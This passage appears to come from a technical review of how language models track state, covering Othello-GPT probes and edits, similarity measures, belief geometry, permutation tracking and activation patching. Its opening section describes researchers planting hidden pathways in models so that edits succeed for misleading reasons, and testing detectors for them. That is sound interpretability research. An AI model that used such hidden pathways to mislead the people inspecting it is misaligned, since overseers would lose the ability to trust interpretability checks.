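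Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily a successful edit could mislead researchers. They used four general language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change, but an edit could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which edits had succeeded because of them.

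Checking whether the edited activations looked normal didn't help identify the edits that worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activations had an AUROC of about 0.21 to 0.38 for most of the planted pathways and never above 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. If anything, those edits were closer to natural activations than the others.

A better method is to check what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen reran each edited model while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks a lot, the edit probably relied on unusual activity. This test identified the misleading successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

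Such cases seem to be rare in some models without planted pathways, but not all. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task for one kind of edit, found by searching for a way to change the answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information.

How researchers find an edit affects the risk that it works for the wrong reason. When Liu and Chen trained edits directly to produce the desired pronoun, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. The Othello edits are safer because the probes learn to read boards, not to produce particular moves. The exception is Lee and colleagues' search over strengths, which could favour a combination that works for the wrong reason.

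An unnatural pathway is also an unlikely explanation for the main Othello results, because it would have to produce the correct set of moves on board after board. A pathway that pushes the output in one direction can easily turn "he" into "she". To handle the altered board after E3 and D3, it would have to remove C4, add D2 and D6, and keep the other four legal moves, and it would have to make different changes for every other board. An unnatural pathway could still explain some of the edits, and Liu and Chen's test would be a useful check on Othello-GPT, particularly with the impossible boards.

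### From board games to general language models

The evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board is strong. The model meets both conditions for a world model, since a probe can recover the board state and editing that state changes the model's predictions to fit the edited board. The edits don't show how the network computes the board, and it could still be using many local rules to do so.

The implications for general language models are less clear. Othello-GPT has one task, and the board determines which moves are legal after any sequence of moves. A general model predicts many kinds of text, and tracking a particular situation may improve only a small share of its predictions. It could be able to represent a board or a room and still use word associations most of the time.

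Experiments on general models also give researchers fewer precise predictions to check. The edits to BART and T5 are some evidence that such models use a stored state, but they covered only emptied beakers, and Liu and Chen's tasks have only two possible answers. Changing one disc in Othello implies a precise set of legal moves, whereas changing an object in a story affects some sentences and leaves many others equally plausible. Davis and colleagues also point out that researchers can use the rules of chess to decide which features to look for, while ordinary language offers a vast number of candidates.

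A more useful question may be how much these models depend on the stored state. Gupta and Leslie used edits to measure this in models that solve Rubik's Cubes. They replaced the stored cube with a different one and counted how often the model chose a good move for the new cube. Models that had also learned to predict the cube's state did so more often, which Gupta and Leslie take as a sign that these models rely more on the stored state. However, part of the difference may come from the probes. A probe that reads one model's cube more accurately can also edit it more accurately, which would raise the success rate even if both models relied on the cube equally.

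## Comparing a model's representations of the same state

If a model tracks the state, its activations should be similar whenever the state is the same, even if the text reaches or describes that state differently. Researchers usually apply probes and edits to one history at a time, but they can also compare activations from two histories, two games or two networks, or compare the directions that probes find in those activations. The compression test checks for the same kind of similarity in the model's output.

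### Cosine similarity and Procrustes alignment

The most common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

Two networks can store the same information along different directions, because nothing in training determines which direction represents "D4 is mine". Procrustes alignment allows for this by taking two lists of vectors in matching order, A and B, and finding the rotation R (possibly with a reflection) that minimises ‖AR − B‖. It then measures the cosine similarity between each rotated vector and its partner. A rotation preserves the angles within a set, so two sets can match perfectly only if those angles are the same in both.

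Suppose a network has only two activations. In one game, the direction for "D4 is mine" is (1, 0) and the direction for "E4 is mine" is (0, 1). In a second game, they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The raw cosine similarity is 0 for both facts, but a quarter turn raises it to 1. In a third game, the two directions are at 40° and 70°. Rotation keeps the first game's directions 90° apart, so it can't match them both to directions that are 30° apart. The best rotation turns them by 10°, which leaves each one 30° from the third game's direction for the same fact, a cosine similarity of 0.87. Two sets of directions can therefore get a high score even when the angles within each set are quite different.

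### Othello with scrambled move names

*MetaOthello* compares the board directions that one network learns for two different games. The researchers trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million sequences from each of two games, usually ordinary Othello and one of these variants:

- Iago has the same rules as Othello but scrambled move names, so the token for D3 refers to a different square.
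- NoMidFlip changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- DelFlank has a different starting position, lets players move next to any of their own discs and removes trapped discs from the board.

The researchers then trained linear probes for each game. Each probe has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. The table compares the directions for ordinary Othello with those for each variant.

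| Compared with ordinary Othello | Raw similarity | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions (from shuffled probes) | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The raw similarity for Iago is no better than chance, but a rotation makes the two sets of directions match almost perfectly. The same rotation also makes random directions look fairly similar, so the baseline for that match is 0.68, not 0.

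### Why random directions align

If each set has only one vector, a rotation can always turn one exactly onto the other. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable angles, which is plenty for matching 192 vectors. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so any two random sets have nearly the same internal angles. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, a rotation can no longer match random sets this closely. For 51,200 pairs of random vectors in 512 dimensions, the expected score after alignment is below 0.1.

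The baseline also depends on how the random directions are chosen. For n independent random directions in d dimensions, with n no larger than d, the expected score is roughly 1 − n/(4d), or about 0.9 here. The paper's figure of 0.68 is lower, probably because its random directions come from real probes, whose directions are related. For example, the direction for "D4 is empty" should point away from those for "D4 is mine" and "D4 is yours".

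DelFlank's aligned score is unremarkable against a baseline of 0.9. Its raw similarity of 0.67 is more informative because it doesn't depend on a fitted rotation. Iago's 0.98 still stands out, but by less than the paper suggests. *MetaOthello* argues that this comparison needs no separate test data because it compares learned parameters rather than outputs. That seems wrong, since the rotation can overfit. One could check for this by fitting the rotation on 48 squares and testing it on the other 16.

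The researchers did run a held-out test on the activations. They fitted one rotation to paired activations from ordinary Othello and Iago, using all layers and positions. They then gave the network new games of ordinary Othello, rotated its activations at one layer and checked whether it predicted the corresponding Iago moves. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match to the correct probabilities and 0 is no better than giving every move the same probability. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9. With the rotation applied at any one of the first seven layers, it was nearly perfect. This is much stronger evidence than the 0.98, because the rotation worked on new games and the later layers could continue the computation from the rotated activations.

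It is less clear that the network has one abstract board for both games. The near-zero raw similarity would also fit a network that learned Othello twice, with two copies of the same computation in separate sets of directions. A 512-dimensional space has room for both sets of 192 directions.

### Editing one game's board with another game's probe

Similar directions don't prove that a network uses them in the same way, so *MetaOthello* tested this by editing the stored board in one game, adding the probe's direction from another game at all eight layers. For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, these edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits with the game's own directions.

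The DelFlank result shows why the test was necessary, since a raw similarity of 0.67 doesn't settle whether the directions are interchangeable. But an edit can also succeed with a direction that isn't exactly right. If two directions are equally long and have a cosine of 0.67, adding one five times moves the activations as far along the other as adding that other one about 3.4 times. So the successful edits show that the directions overlap enough for the edits to work, but they don't show that the directions are the same.

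A high average similarity can also hide the differences that matter most. The same list of moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. In the last layer, the more often a square's state differs between the two games, the more their directions for that square differ (R² = 0.95). The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, because a filled square stays filled in both games.

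The network also has a small circuit in its fourth and fifth layers that identifies which game it is playing. The researchers pushed this circuit towards one game or the other before the moves had revealed which game it was. Among moves legal in only one of the games, pushing towards ordinary Othello raised the share of probability on Othello moves from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing towards the other game lowered it to 0.01. Two games can therefore share most of a board representation while a small additional signal determines which rules apply. The researchers trained each network only once, so they don't know how much these details would vary between runs.

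### Agreement between models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello (GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5) and found that they had learned highly similar board features. This suggests that the features don't depend on the details of one model's design, although the similarity means less if random features would also look similar by the same measure.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that they have the right board, because models that learn from the same games can make the same mistakes. If two networks trained on Othello both flipped only the outermost discs in a line, as in NoMidFlip, their features could match perfectly while both often had the wrong board. Only a comparison with the true board would reveal the errors.

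Two networks can even have similar representations because neither has learned anything. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 before and after training, using three measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA) and a nearest-neighbour measure. CKA measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in the other. The nearest-neighbour measure checks whether each input has the same closest neighbours in both networks.

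| Measure | Trained networks | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training made the networks much less alike by the first two measures. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few activations that become very large during training and dominate both scores. Nearest neighbours depend only on the order of the distances, so they are less sensitive to such values. The table covers only one pair of models, but it shows that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion.

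A good match between two models' activations didn't guarantee that one model could use the other's. For three pairs of models, a learned mapping found the right match among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. But when Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the mapped activations into the second model as it generated text, they had the intended effect in only one pair. In that pair, they worked in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none for the control.

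*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a general way to set the baseline. The researchers repeatedly shuffle which input in one network is paired with which input in the other, and recalculate the similarity each time. The shuffled scores show how much similarity to expect by chance, which varies with the width and depth of the networks. For most of the scores in this section, this chance level would be a better baseline than 0.

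### Histories that differ only later

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board. Other texts leave the state uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is form a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent such beliefs.

Their training data came from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. One simple example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, depending on which part of the pattern comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point can work out the probability of each:

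| Tokens seen | Next part is 0 | Next part is 1 | Next part is random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

After "0, 1", the observer knows that a random bit comes next, followed by 0. After "1, 0", the pattern could be at either of two points. All three rows give the same prediction for the next token, but their predictions for the token after that differ. A model that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this difference, just as a model that grouped Othello boards by legal next moves would confuse the openings E3 and F4.

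The best-known experiment uses a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point by a fixed rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is the old belief, T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing token x and moving from each hidden state to each other one, and 1 is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Applying this rule repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

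The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear function from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the triangle. The activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the function on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a linear function can't produce this fractal from just any activations.

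In Mess3, distances between beliefs closely match distances between next-token predictions, so the fractal may appear even if the transformer represents only its next prediction. The process with two random bits and a third set by whether they match is a better test, because many of its 36 distinct beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs linearly from all the layers together, but not from any single layer.

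The R² of 0.95 for that process is high partly because the researchers fitted the linear function to reproduce the beliefs. The important result is that the activations contained enough information for a linear function to fit them.

### Later work on beliefs

The shape researchers find depends on where in the network they look. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that Mess3 transformers have an intermediate fractal, after the attention heads and before the MLP, that differs from the fractal of the true beliefs. Attention builds this intermediate fractal by adding up contributions from earlier tokens, and only the final layer matches the true beliefs.

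The method also scales poorly. Shai and colleagues point out that a board game's space of possible beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers a solution. If a situation has independent parts, a network can represent its belief about each part in a separate, perpendicular set of directions. For a board of 64 independent squares, each with three possible contents, this takes 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions instead of almost 3⁶⁴. Othello's squares aren't independent, but the example shows how a network could store a large board in relatively few dimensions.

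In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text that looks like ordinary English while nudging its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone and tried to read from its activations what an ideal observer would believe about the active direction.

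A linear function recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. On the same documents, the R² was still 0.41 for a control network trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven. So most of the score comes from recognising signs of the current direction, and only a small part from learning how the direction changes.

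Jerpelea also describes a problem that applies to any comparison of states. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the right order. But after a switch, the activations still contained traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour, and these traces alone could produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the main plot. A more targeted search still found it, with the true order fitting better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it was much less prominent than the first plot suggested. In Othello, traces of earlier moves could similarly make successive boards look related.

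For large models trained on natural text, the evidence is only preliminary. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like a belief triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. It found 13 candidates. Five passed at least one test of whether position within the shape helped with prediction beyond any single feature, and none of the control groups passed. No one knows the true hidden states of ordinary text, so the candidates couldn't be checked against them.

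### When almost everything looks identical

Raw cosine similarity can be very high for reasons unrelated to the state. Cárdenas Piepereit initially compared words by averaging the activations of all their tokens. In the models that read text from left to right, almost all pairs of words, including random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000. This happened because the activations at the first position in the text were enormous and barely depended on the word. Excluding that position removed the problem.

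Any large shared component has the same effect. *TReC* (2026), which compares the changes moves cause on a Go board, suggests subtracting the representation of the position before the move. This removes what the two resulting positions share with the earlier one, but not the changes every move causes, such as the switch of player. If that shared change has size M, and the parts specific to each move have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to each other, the cosine between the two differences is M²/(M² + 1), which is 0.99 for M = 10.

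Comparisons of a model's representations of the same state need a baseline from different states. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined a chess model that feeds vectors back into itself before it answers. Across 100 different boards, those vectors had an average similarity of 0.992. Without this baseline, a similarity of 0.99 between two move sequences that reach the same board could be mistaken for excellent state tracking.

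### One state reached in two ways

The closest published test uses street maps. Zhong and colleagues trained models on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan and compared final-layer activations after two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. With ordinary next-token training, the average cosine similarity was 0.69, but the output compression score was only 0.11. Their best training method raised the similarity to 0.85 but the compression score only to 0.14, so making the vectors more alike did little to make the models' behaviour consistent.

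One reason may be that cosine similarity depends most on the large components of the vectors, while a small difference can change which turns the model allows. Any error in a long continuation also lowers the compression score. Without a figure for pairs of different states in Manhattan, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.69 comes from the shared location.

The researchers do give such baselines for small maps with 100 locations, but there they compared routes that would reach the same location at the next step. Those routes could be at different locations before that step, so this isn't quite a test of the same state.

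| What the two routes share | Random map | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and next location | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Destination only | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Next location only | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These models were about 97% accurate, so the low scores don't mean they failed to track their location. The vectors contain information about the destination and location, but also much that is specific to the route.

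Such differences can persist because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead of relying on a compact summary. Teoh and colleagues measured the effective number of directions along which their taxi models' final activations vary. The measure equals k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions. It was 160 with ordinary training and 53 when the network also learned to predict its own next internal vector. Training to predict several tokens ahead reduced it to 58 but left the compression score about the same, so more compact activations don't necessarily make predictions more consistent.

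Exact equality is probably the wrong standard. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a language model's activations as, in practice, a lossless copy of its input. If so, two different histories will produce different activations even when they lead to the same state. Those differences matter only if they affect the model's predictions.

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of a model's representations of the same Othello or chess position reached by two orders of moves. Chess would be harder to test, because boards that look identical can differ in castling rights, possible en passant captures or earlier repetitions. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), most apparent matches between positions disappeared once the program took these details into account. Othello is easier, since the discs and whose turn it is make up the whole state.

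The Othello openings E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 are both legal and lead to the same board. Black has discs on D4, E3, E4, E5 and F4, White has discs on D5 and F3, and it is White's turn. Comparing the activations right after these moves would be unfair because the latest tokens differ. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) avoids a similar problem by following two different prompts with the same text, so any difference in the activations must come from the prompts. Both games could likewise continue with D3, which is legal for White, and then with the same later moves. Researchers could compare the activations after each shared move, using pairs of games whose boards differ by one disc as the baseline.

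Researchers could then copy the activations at the latest move from one game into the other. If the network represents both histories as the same board, its predictions should barely change. Copying activations from a board with one different disc should add and remove exactly the predicted moves that depend on that disc.

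## Tracing how a model combines a series of changes

Editing a stored state can show that a model uses it, but not how the model worked it out from the history. To study this, researchers often use a version of the shell game. Objects stand in a row, each change rearranges them, and the model has to give the new order. The order is the state. Each change is a permutation, which specifies where the object in each position goes. Here is an example with three objects and four swaps:

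| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABC |
| 1 and 2 | BAC |
| 2 and 3 | BCA |
| 1 and 3 | ACB |
| 1 and 2 | CAB |

The final order depends on the sequence of the swaps. The first two swaps give BCA, but the same swaps in reverse give CAB. A model therefore can't find the final order just by counting how often each swap occurs.

Grouping the changes differently doesn't affect the result, though. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two. Making that move twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, the correct answer. Because of this property, called associativity, a network can combine several pairs of changes at the same time instead of working through the list one change at a time.

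### Why five objects are harder than four

An attention head can average over all earlier tokens at once, so a transformer can count things in very few layers, however long the list is. With three objects, two rounds of counting are enough. Any permutation of three objects is a rotation of the row by zero, one or two places, sometimes followed by a swap of positions 1 and 2. The first round counts these swaps and records whether the total so far is odd or even (the parity). The second round adds up the rotations, reversing the direction of any that come after an odd number of swaps. In the example, the rotations add up to two places to the left and the number of swaps is even, which gives CAB.

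Four objects have 24 possible orders and need more rounds, but the method still works. Five objects have 120 possible orders. Parity narrows them to 60, but counting can't narrow them any further.

To see why, consider the sequence x, y, undo x, undo y, where x and y are two changes. Any count of the changes comes to zero, since each change cancels its opposite. For rotations of three objects, the sequence does leave the order unchanged. But with five objects, sequences like this can produce all 60 even orders, even if x and y are themselves even, so counting can't distinguish any of those orders.

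### What Merrill and colleagues proved

This difference matters for recurrent networks as well as transformers. State-space models are recurrent networks with a simple memory update that allows training to process a whole text in parallel. Because they carry a memory forward, one might expect them to track states better than transformers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two common designs, S4 and Mamba, have much the same limit as transformers. Neither kind of model can give the order of five objects after lists of every length, under these assumptions:

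- The number of layers stays fixed as the list gets longer.
- The numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the list's length.
- The model answers in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.
- Two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is a widely held conjecture.

TC⁰ contains the problems that a fixed number of layers of logic gates can solve when each gate can count its active inputs. The number of gates also can't grow too fast. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but its gates take only two inputs. The proof shows that S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰, as earlier work had shown for transformers. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes differ, this task lies outside TC⁰.

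The result also applies to chess when the notation gives only the starting square and destination of each move. Merrill and colleagues put a rook and four queens in a row and found a sequence of 12 moves that swaps two of them. A model that could track every possible chess game could therefore track five objects as they swap places. Real games hardly ever look like this, so the proof doesn't show much about how well a model tracks ordinary ones.

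The limit also doesn't rule out success at any particular length. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence's length. If each layer doubles the number of changes the network has combined, 12 layers are enough for 4,096 changes. A model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to track permutations this way.

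Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks with 60 states each: addition on a 60-hour clock, a harder task that repeated counting can solve, and tracking the even orders of five objects. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists on the second and third tasks, although the theory rules out a fixed number of layers only for the third. Training may therefore fail to find a method even when one exists.

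### Following four swaps through a network

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which method transformers actually learn. They trained language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on lists of 100 permutations of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order after every permutation. Most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters that had already learned from ordinary text. The researchers considered four possible methods:

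- One by one: each layer applies one more change, so 100 changes need about 100 layers.
- All at once: the network counts, as described above, and finishes in a fixed number of layers. This works for three objects but, if the conjecture holds, not for five.
- Tree: each layer combines neighbouring groups of changes, so 100 changes need only seven layers.
- Parity and tree: the network first works out whether the order is odd or even, then uses a tree to find the rest.

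In the four-swap example, the tree takes two layers. In the first, attention brings information about swap 1 to the position of swap 2, where the network stores their combined effect, which is to move the first object to the end. It does the same for swaps 3 and 4. In the second layer, the network combines these two effects at the position of swap 4 and gets CAB. It doesn't use the order after three swaps, ACB, to get this result. It computes that order separately because it also has to give an answer after swap 3.

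The method that starts with parity counts four swaps, an even number, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB, half of the six possible orders. The tree then has to determine only one more fact, such as which object is last. The first two swaps put B first, and the last two move the first object to the end, so B is last and the order must be CAB, the only one of the three that ends in B.

Models that used parity on three objects stored the orders as vectors in a similar arrangement, a triangular prism with the three even orders at one end and the three odd orders at the other. The edges between the ends paired each even order with an odd one, but the pairs varied between models, so "which object is last" is only one way to pair the orders.

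### Activation patching

Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching to tell the methods apart. Activation patching involves running a model on two inputs, copying some activations from one run into the other, and measuring how much the answer changes. Unlike an edit along a probe's direction, patching doesn't require researchers to know how the model represents the state.

Suppose the altered list starts by swapping positions 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. The final order is then ABC instead of CAB. The researchers run the model on the altered list, but at one layer they replace the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the original run. Their score is:

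(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

D is the log probability of the original answer minus the log probability of the altered one. A score of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means they fully restored the original answer.

Before the tree's first layer, copying position 1 is enough, because the lists differ only there. After that layer, the final answer depends on the joint effect stored at position 2, so the researchers have to copy positions 1 and 2. After the second layer, the answer is already at position 4, so copying only the first three positions does nothing. The number of positions they must copy doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2 to 4.

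A model that uses parity shows the same doubling in this example, because CAB and ABC are both even. The pattern changes if the altered list starts with a rotation instead of a swap, because the final order is then odd. After the early layers have computed the parity at every position, copying only the earlier positions can correct the rest of the answer but not its parity.

Probes give a second way to distinguish the methods:

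| Method | Positions to copy | Probe for the order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | One more per layer | Improves steadily | Improves steadily or stays flat |
| All at once | All of them after a few layers | Perfect after a few layers | Perfect after a few layers |
| Tree | Doubles with each layer | Success doubles with each layer | Improves with the order, or fails |
| Parity and tree | Doubles, but correcting parity soon requires all of them | Success doubles with each layer | Perfect after a few layers |

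Each trained model showed the pattern of either the tree method or the parity-and-tree method, and the two tests always agreed. The researchers found no sign of the other two methods, even for three objects, where counting would have been enough. In models that used parity, some early attention heads focused almost entirely on odd permutations. For three objects, the clearest such head gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones at 90.1% of list lengths. The highest-scoring head in a model that used only the tree did so at 3.3% of list lengths.

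These patterns are expected from each method, but they don't prove that a model follows that method exactly. Li, Guo and Andreas note that the real mechanism is probably more complicated.

### Which method a model learns

Which method a model learns depends partly on chance. Models with the same design and starting parameters could learn different methods when only the order of the training data changed. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the tree method with this earlier training and the parity-and-tree method without it. Model size made little difference.

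Earlier training could also determine which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use parity, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the tree. Models that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the tree.

Models that used the tree alone usually handled longer lists than models that also used parity separately. In the tree models, accuracy on parity and on the exact order fell below 98% at the same length, while in the others, accuracy on the exact order fell first. In a small test, five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer lists. After training on lists of 25, only the two that learned the tree alone could handle lists of 50. The other three had learned to use parity and the tree together.

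This is good evidence that transformers can learn to compute a state systematically. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the models tested received the correct order after every change. Researchers have found that pretrained models use a different mechanism for stories about objects in boxes.

### When a model tracks only part of the state

A model that loses track of the exact order may still retain some information about it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a four-layer transformer on permutations of four objects for five million updates. It gave the exact order reliably for only about the first nine changes. Between changes 17 and 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it chose the exact order 8.28% of the time, almost exactly the 1 in 12 expected from guessing among the orders with that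 parity.

Shuffling the earlier changes had little effect on similar models' predictions at these lengths, which suggests that the models relied on counts. With even permutations of five objects, where counts are uninformative, models did no better than chance on long lists. The small number of layers probably explains part of the failure, because a tree that doubles the number of changes it combines at each layer can cover only 16 changes in four layers.

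The model tracked one property of the state almost perfectly, although its overall accuracy of about 8% on 24 orders looks close to guessing.

Recurrent networks can learn other partial states. One LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, learned to track five objects by narrowing the 120 possible orders to groups of 24, then 6, then 2, and finally to the exact order. Knowing where one object is leaves 24 possible orders for the other four, so the network seems to have started by following one object, as a person might in a shell game. Following an object requires applying the changes in sequence, so counts alone aren't enough.

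### Swapping variables in code

Language models don't usually receive the correct state after every change. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the task more realistic by turning it into Python sessions. Some commands exchange the values of five variables, and occasional print commands reveal one value. The model learns only by predicting the next token, so it has to infer from the printed values that it should track the variables.

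The researchers first trained Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy depended on frequent print commands and fell quickly as they became rarer. The model didn't learn the task when each command could rearrange all five variables instead of swapping two.

They then trained three networks of 280 million parameters from scratch, on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands. In all five training runs, one version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network, learned to track the variables and kept doing so in longer sessions with rarer print commands. The transformer and a more restricted DeltaNet failed.

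The two versions of DeltaNet differ in one number. At each step, the network multiplies its memory by the matrix

I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a direction of length 1 and β controls how strongly the update acts along it. Suppose the memory holds two values, a and b, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the update turns (a, b) into (b, a), which is a swap. With β = 1, it replaces both values with their average, which loses the difference between them. The restricted version can't use a β above 1.

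In the successful network, only one head consistently used β values near 2. Reducing β in that head sharply lowered accuracy, but reducing it in any other head in the same layer had no effect. This links the theory to a specific part of the trained network.

The failure of the transformer in the code experiment is harder to interpret, because it may have needed more data or a different format. It had 15,000 sessions to learn from, while Li, Guo and Andreas used about 900,000 lists with the correct order after every change. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the format can affect the amount of data a transformer needs. To learn addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 2 million examples when it had to give the running total as each number arrived, but about 1,700 when it could write out all the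 totals afterwards.

Real code also creates a problem for the successful DeltaNet. If a program swaps two variables only when a hidden random number is below 0.5, the model must track both possibilities. Siems and colleagues show that, in some sequences of this kind, these probabilities shrink exponentially when such a network stores them in the natural way, while a recurrent network with a nonlinear update can rescale them at each step.

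### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello is harder to analyse because the effect of a move depends on the board. Replaying a full game would take up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, the student researchers Mitchell describes, looked for the rules that individual neurons follow.

They found many neurons that recognise patterns that make a particular move legal. The 1,036 possible patterns each correspond to a line of discs that a move could trap. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons that each responded to patterns for a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Including all neurons with scores above 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%.

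Together, the 1,036 patterns are the exact rule for legal moves, written out case by case, so calling these neurons heuristics understates what they do. The patterns also take the contents of the squares as input, so they can't replace a record of the board.

The network computes the board from the moves using rules that are more like heuristics. The neuron that responds to A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and the network then takes more layers to reach the right colours. The network also doesn't apply the same rule to similar lines elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that it also uses a simpler algorithm.

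Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The network's legal-move accuracy stayed high when they replaced the activations of well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions, but fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

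They also tested individual rules. For each square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a diagonal line. They then compared the effect in positions where that pattern made the move legal with the effect in positions where a different pattern did.

| Effect on the move | Chosen pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
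| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Same, leaving out the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

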